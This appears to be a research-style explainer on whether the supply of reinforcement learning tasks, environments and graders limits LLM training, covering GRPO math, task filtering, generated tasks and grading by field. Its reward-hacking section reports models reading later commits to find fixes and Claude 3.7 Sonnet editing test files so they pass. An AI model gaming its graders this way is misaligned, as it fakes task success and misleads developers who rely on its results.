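# Supply of Reinforcement Learning Environments and Tasks as a Limit on Scaling

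## Environments, tasks and graders, and what it means for them to run short

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The internet already holds a great many documents for pretraining, but reinforcement learning needs software in which the model can act, instructions to carry out there, and a dependable way to score the result. Somebody has to build these things, or write a program that builds them, so their supply might limit how much computing power the training can use productively.

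An **environment** is the software setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a simulated website. It includes the actions available there and their effects. A **task** is one instruction in an environment, together with a grader. The **grader** is the program, test suite or AI judge that scores the result; many papers call it a verifier. An **attempt** is one complete try at a task by the model, which papers also call a rollout or a trajectory. The **reward** is the number the grader gives an attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

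### One coding task, from bug report to weight update

Programmers produce most of what a coding task needs in the course of their ordinary work. Users of open-source software report faults as "issues" on GitHub, which hosts such projects. A programmer then writes a fix and submits it as a "pull request", often with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company turned these records into tasks. DeepSeek mined millions of issues paired with pull requests, and kept those with a reasonable description, a matching fix and a test for that fix. An AI agent (a model that uses software tools over a series of steps) then installed each project and the software it depends on. DeepSeek counted an environment as built only if the human programmer's fix made at least one failing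 test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

*SWE-World* (2026) represents a finished task as four items: a repository, which is the project's source code and its history; a commit, the saved version from which the model starts; a problem statement, such as a bug report; and a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code's behaviour. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), the model works inside a Docker container, an isolated software setup with the project ready to run, where it can execute code and see the results. Some of the tests there check whether the model has resolved the issue, and others check that older features still work.

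The model receives general instructions along with the bug report. Those printed in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) advise it to look around the repository, write a script that reproduces the error and edit the source code, and they forbid it, in capital letters, to modify existing tests or add new ones. The model issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each, until it submits a patch, a list of changes to lines of code. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests. Under the rule in *SWE-World*, the reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passes nine of ten required tests gets the same reward as an empty one.

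The model makes several attempts at each task. The training software compares their rewards and then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actions in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse attempts less so. (In the widely used method called GRPO, a task on which every attempt earns the same reward changes nothing.)

In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, each update to the model during training uses 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. That makes about 25,000 attempts, each between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 agent tasks in total, covering coding, web search, data analysis and general planning. At Xiaomi's rate, a training run would go through all of them once in 55 updates.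 Runs can reuse tasks, so this doesn't prove there is a shortage, but it gives an idea of the demand that task builders are trying to meet.

### The parts of an environment, and where it ends

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical blog post, divides the setup into five parts. One of its examples is a shop customer who wants to return an item. The instruction is to handle the return under a written policy. The stored state is a database of orders. The available actions are tools for looking up an order or issuing a refund, plus messages to the customer, whom a second program simulates. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the model followed the policy and communicated properly. The fifth part is the scaffold, or harness, the software that links the model to the other four. It passes the model the history so far, turns the model's reply into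 an action, carries out the action and adds the result to the history.

The bug-fixing task has the same parts, with the container's files as the stored state and shell commands as the actions. Its grader is simpler because it only runs tests, but graders for code can do more. In *MiMo-V2.6*, an AI judge also compares the passing attempts with one another so that better solutions earn more reward. Grading takes 12.7% of the compute used in reinforcement learning for the larger of Xiaomi's two models.

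Sources differ on what belongs to the environment and what belongs to the task. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, published by the research organization Epoch AI in early 2026, treats the grader as part of the task, and the definitions above follow it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, follows the older reinforcement learning convention and treats the grader as part of the environment. In a talk, *RL Environments at Scale* (2025), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public collection of environments, uses "environment" for the entire bundle of tasks, scaffold and rewards. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) instead treats the environment as part of the task, which it defines as a triplet of problem, environment and verification system.

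The choice of definition changes the count, so the number of environments in a company's announcement or a paper's abstract is hard to interpret without the counting rule. Barber and Denain report that coding environments commonly contain one task each, because preparing a repository is fairly cheap. By that rule, 500 issues from a single repository make 500 environments. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, would count one, because another issue in the same repository adds only new content. They require a new environment to change the tools, the format of the stored state, the effects of actions or the way the grader works. They also count the distinct repositories, applications or sites separately, and their 128 coding environments come from 11 repositories. The two rules give similar counts for simulated office software, since one copy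 of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

### From mathematics problems to office work

The first wave of this training needed hardly any environment. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and reported that its performance kept improving as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning. It added that the constraints on scaling this method differ substantially from those of pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described a similar approach in more detail. The developers compared final answers to mathematics problems with known answers and ran programs against test cases, and accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools,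 and its developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because grading took too long. By the end of 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported training on tens of thousands of coding and search tasks, many of them long sequences of actions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, describes imitations of commercial workplace applications and of the specialized systems behind them, and *MiMo-V2.6* adds visual and cybersecurity work. Guo and colleagues had concluded that progress depended on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. The first two were easy to get for competition mathematics, but for a month-end accounting task somebody has to build the accounting system and then decide what counts as a correct result.

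### The Epoch AI interviews

Much of this building happens in private, so published papers cover only part of it. Denain, of Epoch AI, and Barber, a guest author, interviewed 18 people at start-ups that build environments, at the leading AI developers and at "neolabs", newer developers such as the code-editor company Cursor. They asked what environments and tasks look like, how developers use them, what makes a good one and where the field is heading. Nine people answered on calls and nine in writing. Four more checked the material but did not contribute to it.

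The article quotes its interviewees by role rather than by name, and it appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI reserves for more opinionated or informal pieces. Eighteen people is a small group in a fast-growing trade, and founders of environment companies have an interest in buyers believing that good environments are scarce. Their testimony about the difficulty of the work has some support from buyers, since a neolab researcher complained about quality control in much the same terms as a founder did. The interviews are better evidence about daily practice than about whether the whole field faces a limit.

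### Too few, too alike, or wrongly graded

Barber and Denain argue that without diverse, high-quality environments and tasks, putting more compute into reinforcement learning "risks wasting much of it". More exactly, the claim is that an extra unit of compute brings much less improvement with the tasks a developer has now than it would with more tasks, more varied ones or better graders. To establish this, the evidence has to show that a better supply of tasks and graders would restore the gains. Slowing progress on a fixed set of tasks is not enough, since progress might slow for other reasons, such as the size of the model.

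The simplest kind of shortage is having too few tasks. Once a model has mastered a task, further attempts use computing power and teach it almost nothing, so a small pool is soon exhausted. The size of a pool depends on how strict the builder is, and any builder can enlarge one by relaxing its standards. DeepSeek started from millions of issues with fixes and finished with 24,667 coding tasks. Raw material was plentiful, but projects that would install, run and test what they were supposed to test were scarce.

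A large pool of tasks can still be too uniform. A model trained on a hundred thousand bug reports from the same dozen repositories might keep improving at similar bugs without getting better at spreadsheets, or even at unfamiliar codebases. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on Korean office tasks. Existing collections for training agents concentrated on web navigation, search and software engineering, and more tasks of those types would not have helped, so the developers had to generate their own office tasks.

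A faulty grader may reject correct work or pass incorrect work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model given a carelessly prepared repository might look at later commits, which already contain the fix. The tests then pass, the reward is 1, and training strengthens the habit of hunting for the answer. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a similar fault in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which edited test files so that the tests would pass. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward by exploiting a fault in the grader or environment instead of doing the task. More computing power can then do harm, because it gives the model more practice at exploiting the fault. Guo and colleagues limited rewards from a learned model of human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one stage of training, because they had found that longer exposure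 could lead to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports using a standard training method and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to nearly the same three properties: the scale, diversity and verifiability of DeepSeek's generated data and environments. This is a developer's judgement of its own work, and it does not separate the effects of the three. It also compares better tasks with cleverer algorithms, whereas the claim at issue compares them with more computing power. If anything, the report's evidence on that point goes against the claim, because scores on coding benchmarks kept rising as DeepSeek extended the training, so its pool of tasks had not yet run out.

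### Expensive, or unobtainable in time

Tasks can be expensive without being a bottleneck. If a developer can buy as many good tasks as it wants at the going price, it can divide its budget between tasks and computing power so that it uses all of both, and the only effect is that training costs more. Tasks become a bottleneck when extra money brings few extra tasks within the months that a training run allows. The developer then has to leave computing power unused, use it on tasks the model has already mastered, or accept worse tasks.

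Some of what Barber and Denain heard fits the more serious case. One founder's company could have earned more if it had been able to produce tasks faster at the required quality. Another founder had little trouble finding experts to write tasks but struggled to manage them and check their work. Money eases that sort of problem slowly, since a firm needs time to train supervisors and build a system of checks.

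He and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that data for training agents is "effectively unbounded in supply" because programs can now generate tasks and environments. The developer's problem, they write, is deciding what to generate. But the founders were describing work that people write and check by hand for leading AI developers, while He and colleagues ran their experiments on small models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with tasks and environments that came largely from programs. It is unclear how far generated tasks and environments can replace handmade ones, though for some kinds of work developers have little choice but to try. Real office work is proprietary, as the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* points out, and human demonstrations cannot cover hundreds of occupations.

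## Why tasks stop teaching a model, and how pools are refilled

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a task changes the model only if some attempts at it score better than others. The training software collects a group of G attempts at the same task and gives each one an **advantage**, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the actions in that attempt. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an openly published training system, gives the formula:

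advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and one of them earns the reward of 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. With four successes, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the developer has paid for eight attempts that leave the weights unchanged.

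### The chance of a mixed group

If a model passes a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure, is therefore 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 2% with eight attempts, 0.98^8 is about 0.85, so the chance of a mixed group is about 15%. Swapping p and 1 − p gives the same result, so a task with a 98% pass rate wastes as much computing power as one with a 2% pass rate.

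| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they update the model. Under the formula above, a success gets an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, or about 7.9 for a single success in 64 attempts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a model sometimes gets a right answer by luck, and the formula then gives that attempt a very large update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division by the standard deviation to avoid this instability. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also omit it in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*.

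Without the division, the combined size of the advantages in a group is proportional to the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, p(1 − p), where p is now the share of the group that passed. This variance peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts pass and falls to about 0.02 when 2% do. A group with one success in eight carries 44% of the weight of a group with four, compared with 66% under the standard formula. Both versions favour tasks of middling difficulty, but the version without the division does so more strongly.

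### How a fixed pool drains

A task with a 50% pass rate produces a mixed group almost every time. Once training has raised the pass rate to 98%, Xiaomi's 16 attempts per task produce one only 28% of the time. If every task in a pool stood at 98%, Xiaomi would have to attempt about 5,700 tasks to fill one 1,568-task update with mixed groups. A developer therefore notices that each useful update requires attempting more tasks well before the pool has nothing left to teach.

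The curves in *DAPO* show that the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded kept growing during training, so each batch contained fewer tasks that could change the model. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same process in terms of advantages. As accuracy rises, most advantages cluster near zero, while a shrinking number of failures get increasingly large negative ones.

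Many tasks are useless from the start. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters eight tries at each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, the model got all eight tries wrong or all eight right. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tested a much stronger model on 93 hard problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The model failed 53.76% of them in all eight tries. These problems were a test set, chosen partly because strong models got them wrong, so the figure can't be applied to an ordinary training pool.

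*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports the most extreme figure. It trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters and found that only 1.5% of groups were mixed on Python programming, compared with about 14% on graph problems and on a number puzzle called Countdown. New Python tasks might not have helped much. At the start, eight attempts at a Python task nearly always gave eight different programs, but later the model wrote the same program every time, so every attempt earned the same reward. A high share of dead groups can therefore result from a fault in the training as well as from running out of tasks.

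A pool of tasks with a wide range of difficulty lasts longer than its size alone would suggest, because tasks that teach a model nothing now may become useful as it improves. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from uniform rewards to mixed ones as the model improved. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended planning for this by including some tasks with a 0% pass rate, some at 5% and some at 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as the model masters the easiest.

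### The thresholds that developers use

Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3% at the start, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These thresholds are consistent, since a task with a 2% pass rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. A task with a pass rate of exactly zero may also be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

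One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds on around 70% of attempts. That is surprisingly early, because a group of eight attempts at that rate still contains both successes and failures 94% of the time, and the variance is 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. The rule makes sense only for a developer with harder tasks available. A developer with a small pool would do better to keep using the task, and published cut-offs are often higher. For example, POLARIS, a training recipe that Koyluoglu describes, drops problems once accuracy exceeds 90%.

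Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to a task's value. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* cites SWE-smith, a project that plants bugs in working code. SWE-smith's difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task, but not how much the task helped in training.

### How often a developer can reuse a task

Developers can also reuse the same tasks. Tan, Geng and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). They fixed the total number of problems a model would see and varied how many of them were different. One run might use the whole collection once, while another used a twenty-fifth of it 25 times. Performance on held-out problems did not get significantly worse with up to 25 repeats. At 100 repeats, the model overfitted, becoming tuned to its training problems at the expense of new ones.

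At Xiaomi's rate, using each task 25 times would stretch DeepSeek's agent tasks from 55 updates to about 1,360. But Tan and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and their smaller collections kept the same mix of difficulties as the full one, so it is unclear whether 25 repeats of a long office task would be as harmless.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives a stricter limit, based on a run in which a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters went through one training set 20 times. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 72%. The later passes also narrowed the range of solutions, so the model became less likely to find at least one correct answer in many tries. No comparison run used fresh problems, so the plateau might reflect the limits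 of the model more than the repetition.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on a single mathematics problem matched training on thousands, and that test performance kept improving after the model had mastered the problem. The paper concludes that the model already had the ability and training only brought it out. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this reading. One-example training worked where the model was already suited to the kind of task, but did very little on difficult logic problems where it was not. The result is therefore weak evidence that tasks are dispensable. A developer buys accounting tasks because the model cannot yet do accounting, and in that case one example is unlikely to help much.

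Longer training on an existing pool can also raise scores, even after a stall that might suggest the tasks are exhausted. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The first of its eight stages ended with unstable training and falling scores. NVIDIA then reset the optimizer (the component that calculates weight changes) and the reference copy of the model, which is used to penalize the model for drifting too far from it. Training resumed with the same tasks and settings, and scores rose again. When progress flattened later, NVIDIA raised the number of attempts per task from 16 to 32 and made two more resets, and scores improved again.

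### Choosing tasks that still teach

The easiest remedy is to drop tasks that teach the model nothing. *DAPO* does this through dynamic sampling, in which the software has the model attempt more tasks than the batch needs, discards every group of attempts that all earned the same reward, and continues until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. This step raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. That was the largest gain from any change in the report, though the developers added this one after all the others.

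The discarded attempts still cost money. Koyluoglu proposes predicting which tasks will give mixed results. His method sorts problems into nine bins according to how many of eight attempts the model got right before training. During training it estimates how much the rewards in each bin currently vary, draws mostly from the bins with the most variation, and occasionally returns to neglected bins in case they have become useful. Dynamic sampling needed 2.1 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. Filtering the pool once, before training, gave half to two thirds of his method's gain.

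The absolute improvement was small. Training on randomly chosen problems raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.6%, and the adaptive method raised it to 42.9%. More importantly, random selection stopped improving at 16,000 attempts, while the adaptive method was still improving at 32,000, the largest budget Koyluoglu tried. Better selection thus let the model keep learning from the same pool as computing power increased, so part of an apparent shortage of tasks can come from poor use of the tasks a developer already has.

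Filtering can have drawbacks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a run in which accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards hard tasks when a small group of attempts happens to contain no success, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. Dropping mastered tasks can also cause problems because models forget, so the method in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) revisits them at intervals. Setting tasks aside for a while therefore seems safer than deleting them. No filter helps with a task whose true pass rate is zero, because no attempt will succeed.

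### More attempts, partial credit and hints

When a model rarely solves a task, a developer can have it make more attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, going from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of getting both successes and failures in a group from 15% to 73%, but takes eight times as much computation. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 with models of 7 billion parameters. For a given number of different problems, groups of 32 gave the best result. For a given amount of computing power, smaller groups did better when that amount was low and larger groups did better when it was high. A developer with plenty of computing power can therefore use larger groups to make up for a shortage of tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* avoids some of the extra computation by reserving the additional attempts for hard tasks.

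Partial credit can also distinguish between coding attempts that would all earn zero under the all-or-nothing rule. *Scaling Up RL* sets the reward for a programming problem to the fraction of tests passed, so eight imperfect programs can earn different rewards and the model can learn from the differences. The risk is that the model learns to pass only the easy tests.

A hint might produce a success when more attempts don't. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the set of problems with a success rate near zero the "dead zone". On its collection of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% with 16 attempts at each. The paper's remedy is to give the model the opening of a known solution and let it finish. A longer opening makes the rest easier, so the developer can adjust the length until some attempts succeed and others fail. This made a substantial fraction of the problems in the dead zone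 learnable. *P^2O* (2026) instead adds general advice to the instructions, using a separate program to search for wording that works. On 1,980 hard problems, the advice hardly changed the overall variance of rewards, but it restored some variance on problems where all six attempts had failed.

The first kind of hint requires a worked solution, which mathematics problems often include. A bug report comes with the programmer's final patch, which shows the corrected code but not the searching and testing that an agent has to learn. For much office work, nobody has recorded even the result.

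### Generating tasks at a 50% pass rate

A developer can also train a second model to write tasks of the right difficulty. *GenEnv* (Jiacheng Guo, Ling Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the generator, writes a batch of tasks along with the means of checking them, and the other, the agent, attempts them. GRPO then trains the agent on its successes and failures. The generator receives a reward of exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), where p̂ is the agent's success rate on the batch and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from 0.5. The reward is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The generator learns by imitating its own past tasks, with more weight on those that received higher rewards.

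The choice of 50% follows from the variance argument. The paper proves that the expected squared size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), assuming successful and failed attempts don't differ too much in how strongly they affect the weights. In the experiment, the agent's success rate on generated tasks began at 13.8%, then stayed between roughly 40% and 60% for most of the training. Meanwhile, the answers the tasks required grew from 137 to 204 tokens, which the paper treats as an indirect sign that the tasks got harder.

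The agent's average over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Much of that improvement may come from having fresh tasks, so the better comparison is with a generator that kept writing new tasks but received no training. GenEnv beat that untrained generator by 12.3%. On one validation test, GenEnv scored 0.458, against 0.438 for a fixed collection of tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance, which was 3.3 times the size of the original training set. Aiming tasks at the right difficulty seems to help, but these margins are modest and come from short tasks and a small model.

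A 50% pass rate doesn't guarantee that a model can learn from a task. If the task is to guess a coin toss, the model will pass half the time forever and learn nothing. Ambiguous instructions or an unreliable grader can have the same effect, and rewarding a task generator for the pass rate alone doesn't discourage it from producing such tasks. RLVE, a set of environments that a later section covers, avoids some of these flaws by using ordinary programs to create and check its tasks while it raises their difficulty.

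### Rebuilding tasks that the model has mastered

A developer can make old tasks harder instead of writing new ones. Sancaktar and colleagues had a large model write a programming problem and revise it five times. If another configuration of the same model succeeded in more than 65% of its attempts, the writing model made the problem harder, and if every attempt failed, it made the problem easier. In one example, a single revision cut the pass rate from 87.5% to 25%. Adding 20,000 of these problems to 25,000 real ones, without increasing the training budget, mostly gave better results on coding tests than training on 81,000 real problems. Going from 25,000 to 81,000 real problems had brought little improvement.

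*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks harder by changing the environment while keeping the goal the same. An AI model proposes an obstacle, such as an extra step before a file becomes readable. A program then checks that the goal and the grader are unchanged and that an agent can still reach all the information it needs. If the new version passes, the model adds another obstacle to it, up to a total of ten. On Claw-Eval-Live, a benchmark of 105 workplace tasks, the success rate fell from 86.67% to 28.57% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and from 82.86% to 5.71% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each accepted version took about 89,000 tokens to produce, fewer than a single attempt at one of Xiaomi's training tasks uses.

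It is less clear that the new versions are harder in a useful way. In one task, the agent has to match customer, bank and invoice records and report the discrepancies. In the original, it could read everything it needed from three files. In the rebuilt version, the accounting was the same, but DeepSeek's model made 171 tool calls to look up links, prepare exports and repair an index, and it reached the limit of 50 turns before writing the report. When Jing and colleagues removed the added dependencies from 15 rebuilt tasks, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The method mostly tests persistence in getting information, which real office work also requires, but it doesn't teach a model any more accounting.

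Even so, models that learned from attempts in the rebuilt environments scored 7.00 to 14.61 percentage points higher on the original benchmarks than models that learned from an equal number of attempts in unmodified ones. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example solutions, so it is not yet known whether rebuilt tasks would also restart stalled reinforcement learning.

### Problems from experts, and problems nobody has solved

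Developers can instead ask experts for harder problems, but models can already solve some of what experts write. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* reports that three leading models each scored above 83% on four public collections of operations-research problems, and above 98% on one of them. The Shenzhen developers therefore assembled 131 new problems, most of them prepared by experts. Three strong models all solved 38 of these at the first screening, which left the 93 hard problems mentioned earlier. These problem sets are tests rather than training pools, but when a developer orders training problems, some will likely be too easy on delivery, and the rest will likely get easier as the model improves. A developer who relies on experts therefore has to keep commissioning harder problems from a shrinking group of people able to write them.

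Open problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty because nobody needs to know the answer in advance. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof, can grade a proof of a statement no one has proved before. The expert only has to state the problem correctly in the checker's language. If the statement might be false, the grader can also accept a proof that it is false.

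Such problems still have to produce mixed groups. If a model succeeds in one of every thousand attempts at a problem, a group of 64 attempts contains a success only about 6% of the time, and there is no known solution to draw a hint from. A developer could split the problem into smaller steps with higher pass rates, but choosing useful steps is a good part of the research. The method also works only where formal proof is possible, so it doesn't help a developer who has run out of accounting tasks.

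## Which kinds of work can be graded automatically

A proof checker can grade proofs of any number of new theorems, but no program can decide in general whether an accountant has kept a company's books well. Developers built their first tasks in fields that already had cheap automatic graders, and a researcher told Barber and Denain that this is why "code and math are most plentiful." One founder expected office tasks to grow quickly next, because the leading developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

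### What makes a task easy to grade

A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that tasks vary widely in how long checking takes compared with solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

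Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution (low noise).
5. The score ranks solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

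Reinforcement learning requires grading that is fast and works at large scale. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each piece of freelance work by an AI agent, taking 11.4 minutes each on average. Grading the roughly 25,000 attempts in one of Xiaomi's updates this way would take about 14,300 hours, a year's work for seven people. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, adds that the environment must be resettable. A model can try to fix the same bug 16 times from the same starting point, which it couldn't do when negotiating a contract with a client.

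Developers can make some work easier to grade by doing research in advance to prepare an answer key or a thorough set of tests. A program can then check any number of attempts. Whether work can be graded automatically therefore depends partly on this preparation, as well as on the work itself.

Benchmarks most often fail the last condition. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, which gives a finer score for a model. But GRPO compares attempts at a single task, so averaging over many tasks doesn't help distinguish between eight failed attempts at one task, which all score zero.

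Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks he relies on therefore include hardly any hard-to-grade work, so AI's success on them can't show that it does worse on such work.

### Graders for eight kinds of work

| Work | Usual grader | What the grader misses |
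|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a final answer | Comparison with the known answer | Bad reasoning or a guess that gives the right answer |
| Formal proof | Proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Code | Unit tests | Faults that no test covers; poor design |
| Databases and software tools | Comparison of the final records or answer with a reference | Careless steps along the way; good outcomes that differ from the reference |
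| Office documents | Comparison with a reference file, or an AI judge with a list of criteria | Whether an employer or client would accept the document |
| Law and medicine | AI judge with a list of criteria, often from experts | Errors outside the list; questions on which experts disagree |
| Laboratory science | Recorded results, a simulation or a new experiment | Whatever the simulation leaves out; new experiments are slow |
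| Work judged over months | A short-term substitute, if any | The eventual outcome |

Even in mathematics, a correct final answer is incomplete evidence of sound reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by criteria, describes graders that penalize spurious steps that an answer check would accept. A model can also guess correctly, and one that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which makes lucky guesses much less likely.

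A proof checker rules out both faults if someone writes the statement and the proof in its language. For a major theorem, that translation used to take specialists years. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, so far more of existing mathematics may soon be checkable by a program.

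Tests for code cover only what somebody thought to test. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. Tests also don't measure the quality of a design. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, though some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

When a task uses software tools, the grader can often compare the result with a stored answer, such as the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. *WebFactory* (2026), a system for training web agents, scores answers by F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference. F1 gives partial credit, so an answer with nearly all the right words but the wrong price could still earn some of the reward. Programs can check enough of these tasks to build fairly large training sets. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compares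 training on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 checked computer-use tasks. The larger sets gave better results throughout training, and the curve for the largest had not levelled off.

A slide deck has no single correct version, so developers give an AI judge a **rubric**, a list of criteria for a good result. Rubric scores can differ from judgements of the whole document. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists rubric scores and Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 have nearly the same rubric score, 61.5% and 61.2%, but Opus is 131 Elo points ahead, which on the usual scale means winning about 68% of comparisons. The comparisons evidently depend on something the rubric doesn't measure.

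A legal document may be unusable even if it meets most of its criteria. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports that the model met 92.0% of the criteria on average in a legal benchmark, but met all of them on only 16.91% of tasks. If the misses fell at random, tasks with about 21 criteria would produce that result, since 0.92^21 is about 0.17. A developer who rewards the share of criteria met gets a finely graded score but also rewards documents that contain mistakes. Rewarding only perfect work avoids this, but produces many more groups in which every attempt scores zero.

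Even benchmarks that people grade by hand leave out work that takes months to judge. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, excluded search engine optimization because evaluators would have had to wait for the results. A developer could instead reward an expert's early estimate of success, but the model would learn to impress the expert.

### Work that is easy to check but hard to set

A program can compare a finished pivot table (a spreadsheet summary) with a reference in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to invent a realistic dataset, think of a request that an analyst might receive, and make the task hard enough that the model sometimes fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered knowledge of the field and skill in prompting more important for this work than expertise in machine learning. Task writers also need to know how people use the software and what current models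 can't yet do. One researcher thought the best candidates were people who had created benchmarks that others used.

Programs can write some kinds of gradable tasks without a person writing each one. *MiniMax-M1* describes generators that produce logic puzzles at a chosen difficulty, along with rule-based graders. But a person still has to design each generator, and extra puzzles from the same generator add little variety.

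### Rubrics as a source of tasks

Rubrics can turn questions without a single right answer into training tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes giving each question its own weighted criteria. In the form that later work uses, the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

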